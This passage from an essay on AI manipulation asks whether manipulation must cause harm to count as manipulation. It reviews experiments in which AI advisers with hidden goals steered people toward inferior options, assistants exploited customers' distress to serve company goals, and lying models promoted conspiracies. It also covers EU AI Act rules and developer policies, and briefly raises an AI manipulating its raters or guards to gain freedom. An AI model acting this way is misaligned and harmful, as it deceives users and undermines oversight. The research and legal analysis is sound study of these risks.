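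To estimate outcome harm, they recorded changes in belief and behaviour. Participants who started at 50 or on the model's side of it counted if their view moved in the model's direction. Those who started on the other side counted only if they crossed 50. If the model was arguing for a lower score, someone who went from 52 to 49 had therefore "flipped", while someone who went from 90 to 55 hadn't.

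More cues didn't reliably mean more influence:

| Domain | AI compared with the cards | Explicit compared with non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions stronger on three of four measures | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both versions stronger on three of four measures | Explicit stronger at reinforcing beliefs, otherwise no significant difference |
| Health | Explicit steering stronger at flipping beliefs, non-explicit *weaker* at reinforcing them | Explicit stronger at flipping beliefs |

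Unlike appeals to guilt and fear, cues that maligned other groups or sowed doubt about the participant's surroundings were associated with more change in belief, though these are only correlations. Results from one country or domain did not reliably predict results in others. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

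Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure process and outcome separately, and the results support that. But the count of cues measures attempts rather than damage, so a guilt trip that a participant dismisses counts as much as one that keeps her from thinking clearly. Akbulut and colleagues partly accept this, since they think attempts can harm people whatever their effect, and a developer can count attempts before releasing a model. The list of cues also omits relying on a busy person's inertia, so the food assistant that silently preselects the bowl would score zero.

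### If the model had been right

Suppose a participant has put 80% of her money in the risky fund, although on reflection she would hate to lose it. The model happens to have the covert goal of steering her toward the stable fund. It frightens her a little, and she cuts the risky share to 40%. The study records a flip because she has crossed the midpoint in the model's direction. It would record the same flip if the model had talked a cautious person out of the stable fund and into a gamble she regretted.

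The measure therefore can't distinguish benevolent manipulation from harmful manipulation, because it records that a person was swayed but not whether this was good for her. Akbulut and colleagues define outcome harm as requiring a change against self-interest, but the proxy lacks that requirement. They acknowledge part of this limitation, calling the measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds for good reasons. They also explain that deliberately causing serious harm in an experiment would be indefensible.

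The tasks make it hard to add the missing requirement afterwards. Choosing a supplement means weighing effectiveness against side effects, and choosing a fund means weighing returns against risk. The better option depends on the participant, and the studies didn't establish what each participant would choose after careful and informed reflection.

The control group's cards were one-sided too, so the comparison shows how much more a chat moves people than such cards do. It doesn't show how far either moved people from what they would have chosen with balanced information, which is the baseline one would want for process harm.

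### Advisers with a worse option to sell

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. It had 233 participants and 699 observations. Participants rated four options before and after talking to an AI adviser, and each choice had a right answer. In financial scenarios they chose things like a fitness tracker, and in emotional ones, how to handle problems like a fight with a close friend.

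The researchers designed one option to be the best. The others had recognisable flaws, such as a subscription that locks the buyer in, or a coping strategy that amounts to blaming oneself. One adviser was neutral, another had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and a third had a similar hidden objective and a set of established influence tactics.

With the hidden-objective advisers, the odds that participants preferred the inferior option were roughly five to eight times as high as with the neutral one. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. Adding the tactics made no clear difference to the main results, much as in the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues. Most participants still called the advisers helpful. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% described the two hidden-objective advisers that way, compared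 with 97.5% for the neutral one.

This is better evidence of outcome harm, because the participants moved toward an option that was designed to be worse. Their choices were hypothetical, though, so nobody ended up with the subscription. It also shows that calling an adviser helpful is weak evidence that it helped.

Every adviser with a hidden objective earned points for steering people to inferior options and none for steering them to the best one. These advisers therefore differed from the neutral adviser both in concealing an aim and in having a bad one. The experiment can't show the effect of concealment alone, or whether the same tactics would have worked as well for a good aim.

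*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap for a different reason. It examines what customer-service assistants write when the company that deploys them has given them a goal the customer can't see. The researchers first asked each of 15 models which of two options it would recommend without any goal. They then made the *other* option the company's goal and collected 619,600 replies across 540 everyday scenarios.

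In one scenario, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When its goal was to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money troubles to do it. Jiang and colleagues compared each message that expressed distress or money troubles with one that said the opposite, such as "I feel calm about this". In the nine open-source models, an openly stated goal raised exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for distressed customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't. The newest GPT model in the study, GPT-6.1-sol, hardly followed the goals.

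Jiang and colleagues never tested a company that wanted customers to take the better option, because the company's goal always conflicted with the model's own recommendation. They acknowledge this and note that they measured what assistants write, not what customers do.

A test with helpful goals would also need a different way to label replies. Jiang and colleagues count a reply as exploitative if it uses the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the company's preferred option. This definition works well when the company prefers the voucher, because poverty is no reason to take less money. If the company preferred the refund, "money is tight, so take the $420" would seem to count as exploitative too, although it is good advice. "You're too upset to think about this, so just take the refund" is much closer to benevolent manipulation. To tell these replies apart, an annotator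 would have to judge whether the customer's situation supports the recommendation.

### Changing the direction and keeping the adviser

Several recent experiments do point the same AI in both directions. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked participants to set up a savings plan and choose between two providers that track the same index. Each provider takes an order commission $\beta$ from every contribution $x$, and a management fee $\alpha$ from the final value. The saver ends up with

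$$(x-\beta)(1-\alpha)\,G$$

where $G$ depends only on how the index moves and is therefore the same for both providers.

As an invented example, suppose provider A charges a commission of 1 and a management fee of 10%, while provider B charges 10 and 2%. Someone who contributes 100 each period gets 99 × 0.9 = 89.1 times $G$ from A and 90 × 0.98 = 88.2 times $G$ from B, so A is better whatever the market does. Someone who contributes 200 gets 179.1 times $G$ from A and 186.2 times $G$ from B, so B is better. The better choice doesn't depend on risk tolerance, which removes the main obstacle to measuring outcome harm with the funds that Akbulut and colleagues used.

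In the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), a chatbot promoted a provider chosen at random. About 64% of participants chose the better provider without advice, compared with about 87% when the chatbot promoted it and about 34% when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with a stake in their choice made no measurable difference.

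A harm condition separates the two groups, because the people whom the chatbot moved to the better provider gained and those it moved to the worse one lost. But the chatbot would have argued just as readily for the other provider if the random draw had assigned it that one. On Gorin's account, this might make the chatbot manipulative in both cases, because its recommendation didn't track the savers' reasons. Others would say that correct arguments about fees are just persuasion, regardless of who told the chatbot to make them. The experiment can't settle this, because Greubel and colleagues varied what the chatbot promoted but not whether it used manipulative means.

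*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to varying both. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for it or against it. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative. But models told to give only accurate information were far less able to promote them.

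So a restriction on means can weaken harmful influence without anyone measuring harm, which gives some support to mechanism conditions as a practical safeguard. However, the restriction concerned accuracy, so it would not rule out the lunch default or many guilt trips, which contain nothing false.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports an experiment close to the example of the two equal dishes. Fifty practitioners of causal inference analysed data with an AI coding agent and made a policy recommendation. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. Participants chose the option it favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, but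 only 15% mentioned the agent.

If both options really were defensible, it is hard to say that choosing one of them harmed anyone. The agent probably didn't manipulate anyone under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition either, because it gave honest reasons. But a coin flip settled most of the analysis, and the experts' own accounts often left that out. People who care about manipulation because they care about who is in control may find this more troubling than many guilt trips. It also suggests that asking people to explain a choice is a poor measure of process harm, since these experts could give good reasons they had borrowed an hour earlier.

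### An experiment built for benevolent manipulation

The experiment by Shen and colleagues already gives a manipulative chatbot both harmful and prosocial aims. Isolating the effect of manipulation would also require advisers with the same aims that use only honest means, and a measure of whether each participant did better or worse.

The choice between fund providers could be adapted for this. Let an adviser always promote provider A. It helps people who contribute 100 and harms people who contribute 200. With the invented fees, the two providers are exactly equal at a contribution of 111.25, so for people who contribute that amount the influence is welfare-neutral. At each level, some participants would get no advice, some would get honest information about the fees, and some would get false urgency or a guilt trip about their families' future. (Nobody can honestly tell the people contributing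 200 that A is better. The honest adviser could only give true but selective facts, and it would probably persuade fewer of them.)

To measure process harm, the researchers wait until participants have chosen, then tell those contributing 100 that their contribution has doubled, remove the adviser, and let them choose again. Provider B is now better, so a participant who understood the fees should switch, while one who chose A out of panic would see no reason to. Repeating the test a month later with new providers would show whether any damage lasted. The researchers should also tell all participants, including those who dropped out, how the adviser worked and ask whether they object.

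Such a study would be large but feasible. It would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in switching from 40% to 30%. With nine groups, that is roughly 3,200 people, fewer than the 3,700 in the Bayreuth study.

Suppose 85% of people contributing 100 choose A after either honest advice or a guilt trip, compared with 64% after no advice. When the contribution doubles, 60% switch plans after honest advice, 20% after the guilt trip and 40% after no advice. The guilt trip then led more people to the better plan but left them less able to respond to a change in the facts. This would be process harm without outcome harm. But if only 20% switch after no advice as well, the guilt trip did no measurable harm compared with no advice. It would then fail the widened harm condition, and anyone who still wanted to call it manipulation would have to base that judgment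 on the guilt trip itself.

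## Harm thresholds in law and in developers' rules

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems, but only if it causes significant harm or is likely to. Several other laws prohibit influence that impairs people's choices, even if it harms no one. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be harmful, and lawmakers have answered both ways, sometimes for the same technique.

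### What Article 5(1)(a) requires

The ban is one very long sentence. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, divide it into four conditions:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
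- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision that those people would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A system is banned only if it meets all the conditions. The technique must also have a plausible causal link to the harm through the behaviour it distorts. That link is missing if a chatbot uses false urgency to sell someone a ruinous investment she had already decided to buy.

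The condition about techniques is broad. According to the European Commission's guidelines, manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situational factors. Nobody has to intend harm. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues for the point that a system may learn such a technique in training without anyone wanting it to. The target may know about the influence, as long as she can't control or resist it. A guilt trip from a running app could therefore meet the condition.

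The distortion has to be substantial, which probably excludes a prefilled cart that the customer can change with one tap. But the Commission also says that to make an informed decision, people must understand how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Few people who accept a default understand its effect on them, so a strict reader could find that even the prefilled cart causes some impairment.

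The main types of harm in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Protecting autonomy is one of the ban's stated purposes, but lost autonomy isn't among these types, so process harm alone is unlikely to be enough for the ban to apply. Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, how it accumulates, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't count as significant.

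The table applies the conditions to the test cases. The last row is the Commission's example, a well-being chatbot meant to help people stay healthy that exploits their vulnerabilities and gets some of them to exercise excessively, without rest or water.

| System | Manipulative technique? | Appreciably impaired decision? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch default | Perhaps, since it relies on inertia | Probably not | No |
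| Reversed default | Perhaps, since it relies on inertia | Probably not | Not from one burger |
| Two equal dishes | Perhaps, since it relies on inertia | Probably not | No |
| Running coach | Perhaps, if the guilt is hard to resist | Perhaps | Not if she enjoys good health and the guilt soon passes |
| Chatbot that pushes extreme exercise | Yes | Yes | Yes, for example a heart attack |

A separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require an appreciably impaired decision, because people in these groups may already be less able to make an informed one, but it does require significant harm or the likelihood of it. *AI Therapy under the EU AI Act*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, points out that a therapeutic chatbot could break this rule even if its provider never intended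 the harmful behaviour.

Lawmakers widened nearly every part of the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation after the first draft, but they kept its harm condition. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) criticised the first draft for requiring intent and covering only subliminal techniques and certain vulnerabilities, which didn't fit the common understanding of manipulation. Lawmakers later added manipulative and deceptive techniques, economic harm and unintended effects, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

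### The chatbot that helps people stop smoking

The guidelines include an almost pure case of benevolent manipulation, in which a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer users toward a healthier lifestyle and get them to quit bad habits such as smoking. Quitting causes them some physical discomfort and psychological stress. The European Commission concludes that the chatbot "cannot be considered likely to cause significant harm", because the discomfort is temporary and unavoidable, and the long-term health benefits outweigh it.

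The Commission lists the chatbot among manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. It doesn't deny that the techniques are subliminal or argue that the users made an informed decision, so harm is the only condition it finds unmet. It adds that the chatbot makes no hidden attempts to influence decisions "beyond promoting healthy habits", which implies that promoting those habits is a hidden attempt. The list also includes security training that exploits employees' biases without their awareness to teach them about phishing.

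Consent has a different effect in the guidelines. According to the Commission, an app that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language is *not manipulative* if it operates transparently and users freely agree to it. The Commission does consider the smoking chatbot manipulative, even though the chatbot does no significant harm. The Commission therefore uses the word "manipulative" without a harm condition, although the Act's ban has one.

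The reasoning about smoking also weighs harm against benefit, which is easier to justify when both fall on the same person. The Commission's example weighs each quitter's discomfort against that same quitter's better health. Suppose instead that the chatbot gets 100 of its 1,000 users to quit but drives three others into severe depression. The company could not easily defend itself by pointing to the 100 who quit, because Article 5(1)(a) covers significant harm to a single person.

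The chatbot may still be unlawful even if it escapes this ban. The European Commission says that other EU law still applies to harmless manipulation, and that nobody may use the exceptions in Article 5 to justify breaking it. The Commission mentions explicit consent as a condition for using subliminal techniques in medical treatment, but there is no mention of consent in the smoking example. A chatbot that actually treats patients could therefore fall outside the AI Act's ban and still break medical law.

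*Reaching the last mile* (2026), which examines patient-support chatbots, concludes that behavioural nudges are lawful when they are transparent and respect autonomy. That is good advice for developers, but the smoking chatbot falls outside the ban even though it doesn't follow it. The guidelines are non-binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes, so a court could rule differently on the chatbot.

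### Laws without a harm threshold

EU media law treats subliminal techniques more strictly. Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive prohibits them in commercial communications, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. A television advert for nicotine patches that hid messages in single frames would break this rule even if it helped viewers quit smoking.

Consumer law has a broader test than the AI Act. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading, aggressive and otherwise unfair practices that can cause an average consumer to make a transactional decision, such as a purchase, that they would not have made otherwise. The decision doesn't have to be worse than the one they would have made. The European Commission says that consumer law doesn't have the AI Act's threshold of significant harm.

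So the restaurant couldn't defend itself by saying the chickpea curry was as good as the spinach. It would have to argue that a prefilled cart isn't an unfair practice, which may well be true. The directive is less relevant to the running coach, because going for a run isn't a purchase. It would be much more relevant if the app used the same guilt to sell its user a premium subscription, even if the subscription was good for her.

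Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't require harm either, but it covers only online platforms, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it does not apply where data protection law does. The Commission counts the *dark patterns* that Article 25 prohibits as examples of manipulative or deceptive techniques under the AI Act when they are likely to cause significant harm, so a design could breach Article 25 without breaching the AI Act.

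California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as a user interface with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decision-making or choice. The definition depends on how the interface affects the user's choice and doesn't mention loss. The main consequence is that agreement obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent. This remedy is mild because the company can ask again with a fairer screen.

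European data protection law is less neutral about results. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Data Protection Board objects to nudging that subconsciously manipulates people into decisions that are bad for their data protection. The same law requires companies to protect data by default, even though a preselected privacy setting relies on inertia just as the lunch default does.

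Sunstein's 2025 book, *Manipulation*, proposes a legal right not to be manipulated. His definition of manipulation doesn't require harm, but he is wary of a law that would cover every salesperson's charm. He most wants to stop practices that trick people out of their money or time. If the right started with those practices, harm would help determine which manipulation to prohibit first, but the stop-smoking chatbot's methods would be no less manipulative.

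### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to the wording of Article 5(1)(a). But the amendment added a nearby ban with a different condition. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, the amendment's new bans apply from 2 December 2026, and the February 2025 guidelines don't cover them.

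The new rule has no harm condition, so an authority doesn't have to show that a particular image hurt the person in it. Lawmakers judged the whole category harmful enough to prohibit. The amending regulation, published by the Council of the EU (2026), describes such images as sexual violence and warns of serious and lasting psychological harm.

They could do this partly because the prohibited act is easy to describe. The Council of the EU defends the ban as closely tailored because it is limited to realistic images of identifiable people, allows images made with consent, and requires only reasonable safeguards from providers whose systems have other purposes. Nobody has an equally precise description of manipulation, and a rule against "exploiting a cognitive bias without explicit consent" would cover most shop window displays.

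In 2025, the European Commission consulted the public on a Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law on dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. These problems mostly concern the technique used, so the law could cover cases that the AI Act's harm threshold excludes.

### Reasons for a threshold, and objections

The European Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans in Article 5 narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines. These fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Such a fine would be disproportionate for manipulation that only leads someone to choose a healthier meal, such as a lentil bowl.

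The range of systems covered is a better explanation for the AI Act's harm condition than the size of the fine. Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, yet its Article 25 has no harm threshold, so the size of the fine can't be the whole explanation. Article 25 concerns the interfaces of online platforms, while the AI Act's ban applies to AI systems in general, including those used in toys and therapy, and can keep a product off the market altogether. The Commission defines manipulative techniques so broadly that, without a harm condition, the ban would cover a great deal of ordinary persuasion.

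The harm condition makes a case harder to prove, which weakens the argument that it is needed for ease of proof. Lost savings are easy to observe, but the conditions are cumulative, so an authority must also establish the technique, the impaired decision and the causal link between them and the likely harm. The harm condition does give defendants some protection against a regulator's contestable view of good reasoning.

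The Commission also concedes that psychological harm is difficult to measure and may accumulate without being noticed right away. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act's drafters clearly envisaged significant harm building up over time. This helps the case against a companion chatbot that makes someone dependent over two years, but the authority still has to connect the dependence to thousands of messages, none of which would look very harmful by itself.

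A harm threshold leaves room for therapy, although an exemption based on consent could largely do the same. *Prohibitions on manipulation and persuasion EU AI Act*, an article published by the OECD, discusses draft wording that exempted AI systems for approved therapeutic purposes if patients gave specific informed consent. The article warns that companies could exploit such an exemption if it were broad or ambiguous. The risk is real, since companies can call almost any app therapeutic. But the harm threshold carries a similar risk, because a company that manipulates people for their own good doesn't need their consent to escape the ban.

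A rule based on consent would also protect people who don't want help, by letting them refuse it. Someone who enjoys smoking, knows the risks and has decided to continue may still live longer if a chatbot secretly gets him to quit. He may have lost something by his own considered judgement, but the improvement in his health counts as a benefit under the guidelines.

The harm threshold works poorly for politics. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing significant harm. Suppose a system exploits voters' fears to move them from one moderate party to another, and they would live equally well under either. No individual voter has suffered much, yet whoever ran the system may have chosen the government.

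The ban's focus on behaviour creates another gap. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argued for extending the ban to the manipulation of preferences. An assistant that slowly changes what a person likes may never cause a decision that anyone can identify as harmful. The Commission's guidelines do, however, include effects on how people form their opinions.

The Future of Privacy Forum describes the overall threshold as high and partly subjective. In an introductory post published about a year after the bans took effect, it also reported that no authority had announced an enforcement action under Article 5. Enforcement had been possible for only about six months, and many national authorities share responsibility for it, so the lack of announced actions doesn't show that the threshold is too high.

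### Rules that developers set for their models

A developer doesn't have to prove anything in court before training its model not to manipulate people, so the legal reasons for a harm threshold are weaker for developers' rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, forbids manipulative techniques whether or not they leave the person worse off. Claude may influence people with evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases.

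Under that rule, the running coach could truthfully remind its user that she planned to run today and would probably regret staying in, but it couldn't tell her that she always lets herself down. The stop-smoking chatbot would clearly break the rule, even if it saved many lives.

Another passage in the constitution lists things that a business using Claude can't make it do to users, including manipulating them *against their interests*. The passage presents this rule as one application of the general norm against manipulation, which has no such limit. The rule would let a fitness company have Claude guilt-trip users for their own good only if it were read alone.

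OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, also prohibits manipulation without setting a harm threshold. The 2025 versions forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda "of its own", including by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. This wording might not cover some benevolent manipulation. An AI coach that exploits a user's guilt to keep her to her own plan, for example, is arguably pursuing her agenda. The document's honesty requirements would still forbid the coach to send false messages.

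The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold of severe harm. It defines a capability level at which a model could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The framework is a plan for dealing with dangerous capabilities rather than a code of conduct for each reply. A model that reaches this level can require costly safeguards or a delayed release, so it makes sense to reserve the level for severe risks.

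The framework concerns what a model *could* do, so a model that gently manipulated millions of smokers into quitting would not necessarily be far below that level, even though it would be doing them good. In the Bayreuth experiment, a chatbot could steer savers toward the better or the worse provider, depending only on which one it was promoting. Evidence that a model can manipulate people for their own good is therefore also some evidence that it could harm them, and a developer that tested only for harmful results would miss that evidence.

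## Whether the harm condition should be dropped

If we drop the harm condition, the rest of the definition has to separate manipulation from ordinary influence. Other conditions could replace it, such as a requirement that the influence be hidden or that the system gain from it. Each misclassifies some cases, and how much that matters depends on what the definition is for.

### Reasons to drop it

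With a harm condition, only one of the four test cases, the reversed default, counts as manipulation. Anyone who thinks that exploiting inertia or guilt is enough for manipulation will say that the condition misclassifies the other three. But someone who accepts the condition will disagree, so dropping it needs to be supported by other arguments.

One argument for dropping the harm condition is that somebody has to decide what counts as harm, which Carroll and colleagues expect to be politically fraught in realistic settings. Suppose a news app gradually turns a reader from a supporter of higher taxes into an opponent. Whether this harmed him depends partly on whether higher taxes are a good idea, so the company would have to take a side on taxes to decide whether it had harmed him. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, raises a similar worry about definitions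 that use an objective standard of what is good for people. Such definitions would permit an AI system to exaggerate the short-term health benefits of exercise, or to conceal a vaccine's side effects so that people keep their justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. In effect, developers or regulators would be promoting their own beliefs and values. Tarsney adds that where nobody disputes what is good for people, paternalism is generally unnecessary.

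A mechanism condition requires value judgements too, such as how guilty someone should feel about a missed run. But people who disagree about taxes can often agree that invented statistics are a bad way to change someone's mind, so dropping the harm condition should at least reduce disagreement about what counts as manipulation.

Another argument for dropping the harm condition concerns safety. Kenton and colleagues want to know about manipulative behaviour even when it helps someone. They take the same view of white lies, which they count as deception, because they think an AI system can usually benefit people without saying anything untrue. They are particularly concerned about a system manipulating the person who rates its answers into rating them more highly, or the person guarding it into giving it more freedom, such as access to the internet. The rater loses nothing by giving a high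 score, and the guard may be no worse off soon afterwards. Any damage may come much later and affect other people. A harm condition could include such damage, but somebody would then have to predict it.

A system that misjudges people's welfare will also misjudge when its own manipulation is harmless. Such mistakes are likely if, as *Evaluating Manipulation* suggests, outsiders often lack critical information. Suppose 100 users of the running app want to stay in today. A run would be good for 80 of them, but the other 20 have sore knees, and the app's data show this for only 10. If the app uses guilt only when it expects no harm, it will send the message to 90 people, including 10 with sore knees. Checking again won't help, because the app would rely on the same incomplete data. The app could find most of those 10 by asking why they want to stay in, but someone who is made to feel guilty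 may just run on the sore knee. A rule against guilt trips would protect them without requiring the app to know who has sore knees.

### Reasons to keep it

A definition without a harm condition may cover too much. Kenton and colleagues admit that theirs includes stories that play on emotions, jokes that briefly create a false belief, and plot twists. They suggest some of these might not count if the system made clear it was providing entertainment. A harm condition excludes them more simply, because a good joke doesn't leave anyone worse off.

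Some researchers would classify all intentional influence by AI systems as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object that almost any AI system influences the people it interacts with, and that many are useful for that reason. Their example is a tutor that uses reinforcement learning to put maths exercises in the order that best improves learning. Its designers want it to change students' beliefs, and it would be useless if it had no incentive to do so.

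The tutor arguably meets all of the four criteria that Carroll and colleagues discuss except harm. It has an incentive to influence students, it adjusts the exercises to do so, and the students don't know why fractions come before ratios. So under a definition that required only incentive, intent and covertness, a good maths tutor would be a manipulator.

But this doesn't show that the missing condition has to be harm. The tutor improves its students' reasoning, so a mechanism condition requiring impaired reasoning would also keep it from counting as manipulative. Another tutor might find that falsely telling students they are about to fail makes them practise more and raises their marks just as much. If the fright soon passes and the better marks are worth it, a harm condition would exclude both tutors, but the mechanism condition would exclude only the first.

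People also defend the harm condition by arguing that influence which helps someone decide better isn't objectionable. We pay therapists, teachers and fitness instructors to influence us, often in ways we don't fully understand at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument by Sarah Buss, who denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject being manipulated. She thinks manipulation is often benign and even valuable, for example in courtship. Someone who agrees might prefer to reserve a critical word like "manipulation" for influence that does harm.

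However, "decide better" could mean making a better choice or becoming better at choosing. The first meaning covers a surgeon tricking a patient into an operation she needs, which many people do find objectionable. Under the second, a mechanism condition already allows most of what teachers and therapists do. The difficult cases involve both. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that improves her capacity for critical self-reflection. This may impair her decision about the class and improve hundreds of later ones. It is natural to say that the teacher manipulated her and that it was worth it, but a harm condition would make that a contradiction.

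### Defining by mechanism and grading by harm

One alternative is to define manipulation by its mechanism and use harm only to judge how serious it is. The taxonomy by Shen and colleagues has roughly this form. Its first part covers hidden influence, exploited vulnerabilities and targeting of the individual, though not all three are required. Its second part covers whether the influence benefits the user or results from competing incentives. Shen and colleagues point out that what is good for society may not be good for the user. For example, a chatbot that steers someone away from driving to work might reduce pollution but override a choice she had considered carefully.

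This handles the maths tutor well, but it has trouble with games. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) discusses a basketball player who taunts her opponent for playing it safe, so that he takes risks and plays badly. She deliberately makes his reasoning worse, so this is manipulation. If he loses a game he badly wanted to win as a result, it is also more serious than the lunch default, which leaves the customer no worse off. Yet many people would object to the lunch default and not to the taunt. Parmer thinks such taunts are more controversial than they seem, but also that the conventions of competitive games could make them permissible. If so, a measure of severity has to account for what people accepted when they chose to play, as well as what they lost.

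### Requiring hidden influence

Carroll and colleagues regard influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not, so only hidden influence can count as manipulation.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk replies with an example from Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. He hides nothing, and he doesn't coerce her, since she could still go.

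Klenk expects some readers to answer that Janice wasn't manipulated because she wasn't clearly harmed. That answer defends the covertness condition by adding a harm condition, so he gives another example, from Gorin, in which the harm is obvious. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other keeps drinking in front of her and offering her drinks, and is open about why. She relapses and loses the promotion. This is clearly manipulative, even though it isn't covert.

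A covertness condition can also be too broad. Carroll and colleagues aren't sure whether it should matter that people don't know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or that it is operating at all. If any of these is enough to make behaviour covert, then nearly everything AI systems do, including ordering maths exercises, is covert for nearly everyone.

### Requiring a benefit to the system

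*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes two AI agents that give someone the same nudge to stand up. One acts because her vital signs suggest a health risk, the other mainly to meet an insurer's requirements for customers' behaviour. The paper describes the second case as possible "exploitative manipulation". The comparison could be taken to suggest that manipulation depends on who benefits.

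But both agents might benefit. If the developers of the health agent rewarded it in training whenever someone stood up, it benefits in Kenton and colleagues' technical sense. The insurer's customer might benefit too, since standing up is as good for her as for anyone else. A better objection to the insurer's nudge, which would apply even if nobody profited, is that it may lead her to believe that her health requires her to stand up right now.

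The condition also excludes some clear cases of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues note that language models can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating text that contains it, such as novels. Suppose a chatbot, imitating how a character in a novel might talk, tells a user that her memory is unreliable and that she should trust only the chatbot. The chatbot is no longer being trained, and it gains nothing from her reaction. Kenton and colleagues require a benefit to exclude random error, but imitation can be systematic even if nothing rewards the system for how the user responds.

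### Exempting what people agree to or would endorse

Carroll and colleagues point out that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more maths. An exemption for such influence would cover the tutor, most fiction and perhaps the basketball player. But someone who agrees to a goal hasn't necessarily agreed to every technique for reaching it, and the influence itself can produce the agreement.

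Suppose the running coach app tells a user all winter that people who miss runs are weak and deserve to feel bad. In spring it asks whether she is glad it was so hard on her. She sincerely says yes, but because she now believes what it told her, her answer can't be used to defend the app.

Asking her in autumn would avoid this problem, but people often can't appreciate good influence in advance. A teenager might dread a poetry course in September and be glad of it by June, for reasons he could only have learned on the course. The poetry teacher and the running coach come out the same if we count only the student's earlier opinion or only the later one. To tell them apart, we have to look at how each changed someone's mind, which requires a mechanism condition.

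Tarsney proposes a test that relies on neither opinion. A statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have all the relevant information and enough time to think. Researchers could approximate these conditions and see what people choose, without deciding what is good for them or what an AI system intends. The test protects someone who knows the risks of smoking, has thought about them and would still choose to smoke. But it doesn't cover the surgeon's trick, because the patient would have agreed to the operation if told the truth and objects only to being tricked.

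### Testing whether the person's wishes made a difference

We can test for manipulation by imagining the assistant having the same conversation with many copies of the customer, who differ only in how much they like each dish. The assistant is probably manipulating them if they all end up with lentils whatever their preferences, and probably just informing them if those who prefer burgers get burgers. This test fits the idea that manipulation is a kind of control, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which lunch is better.

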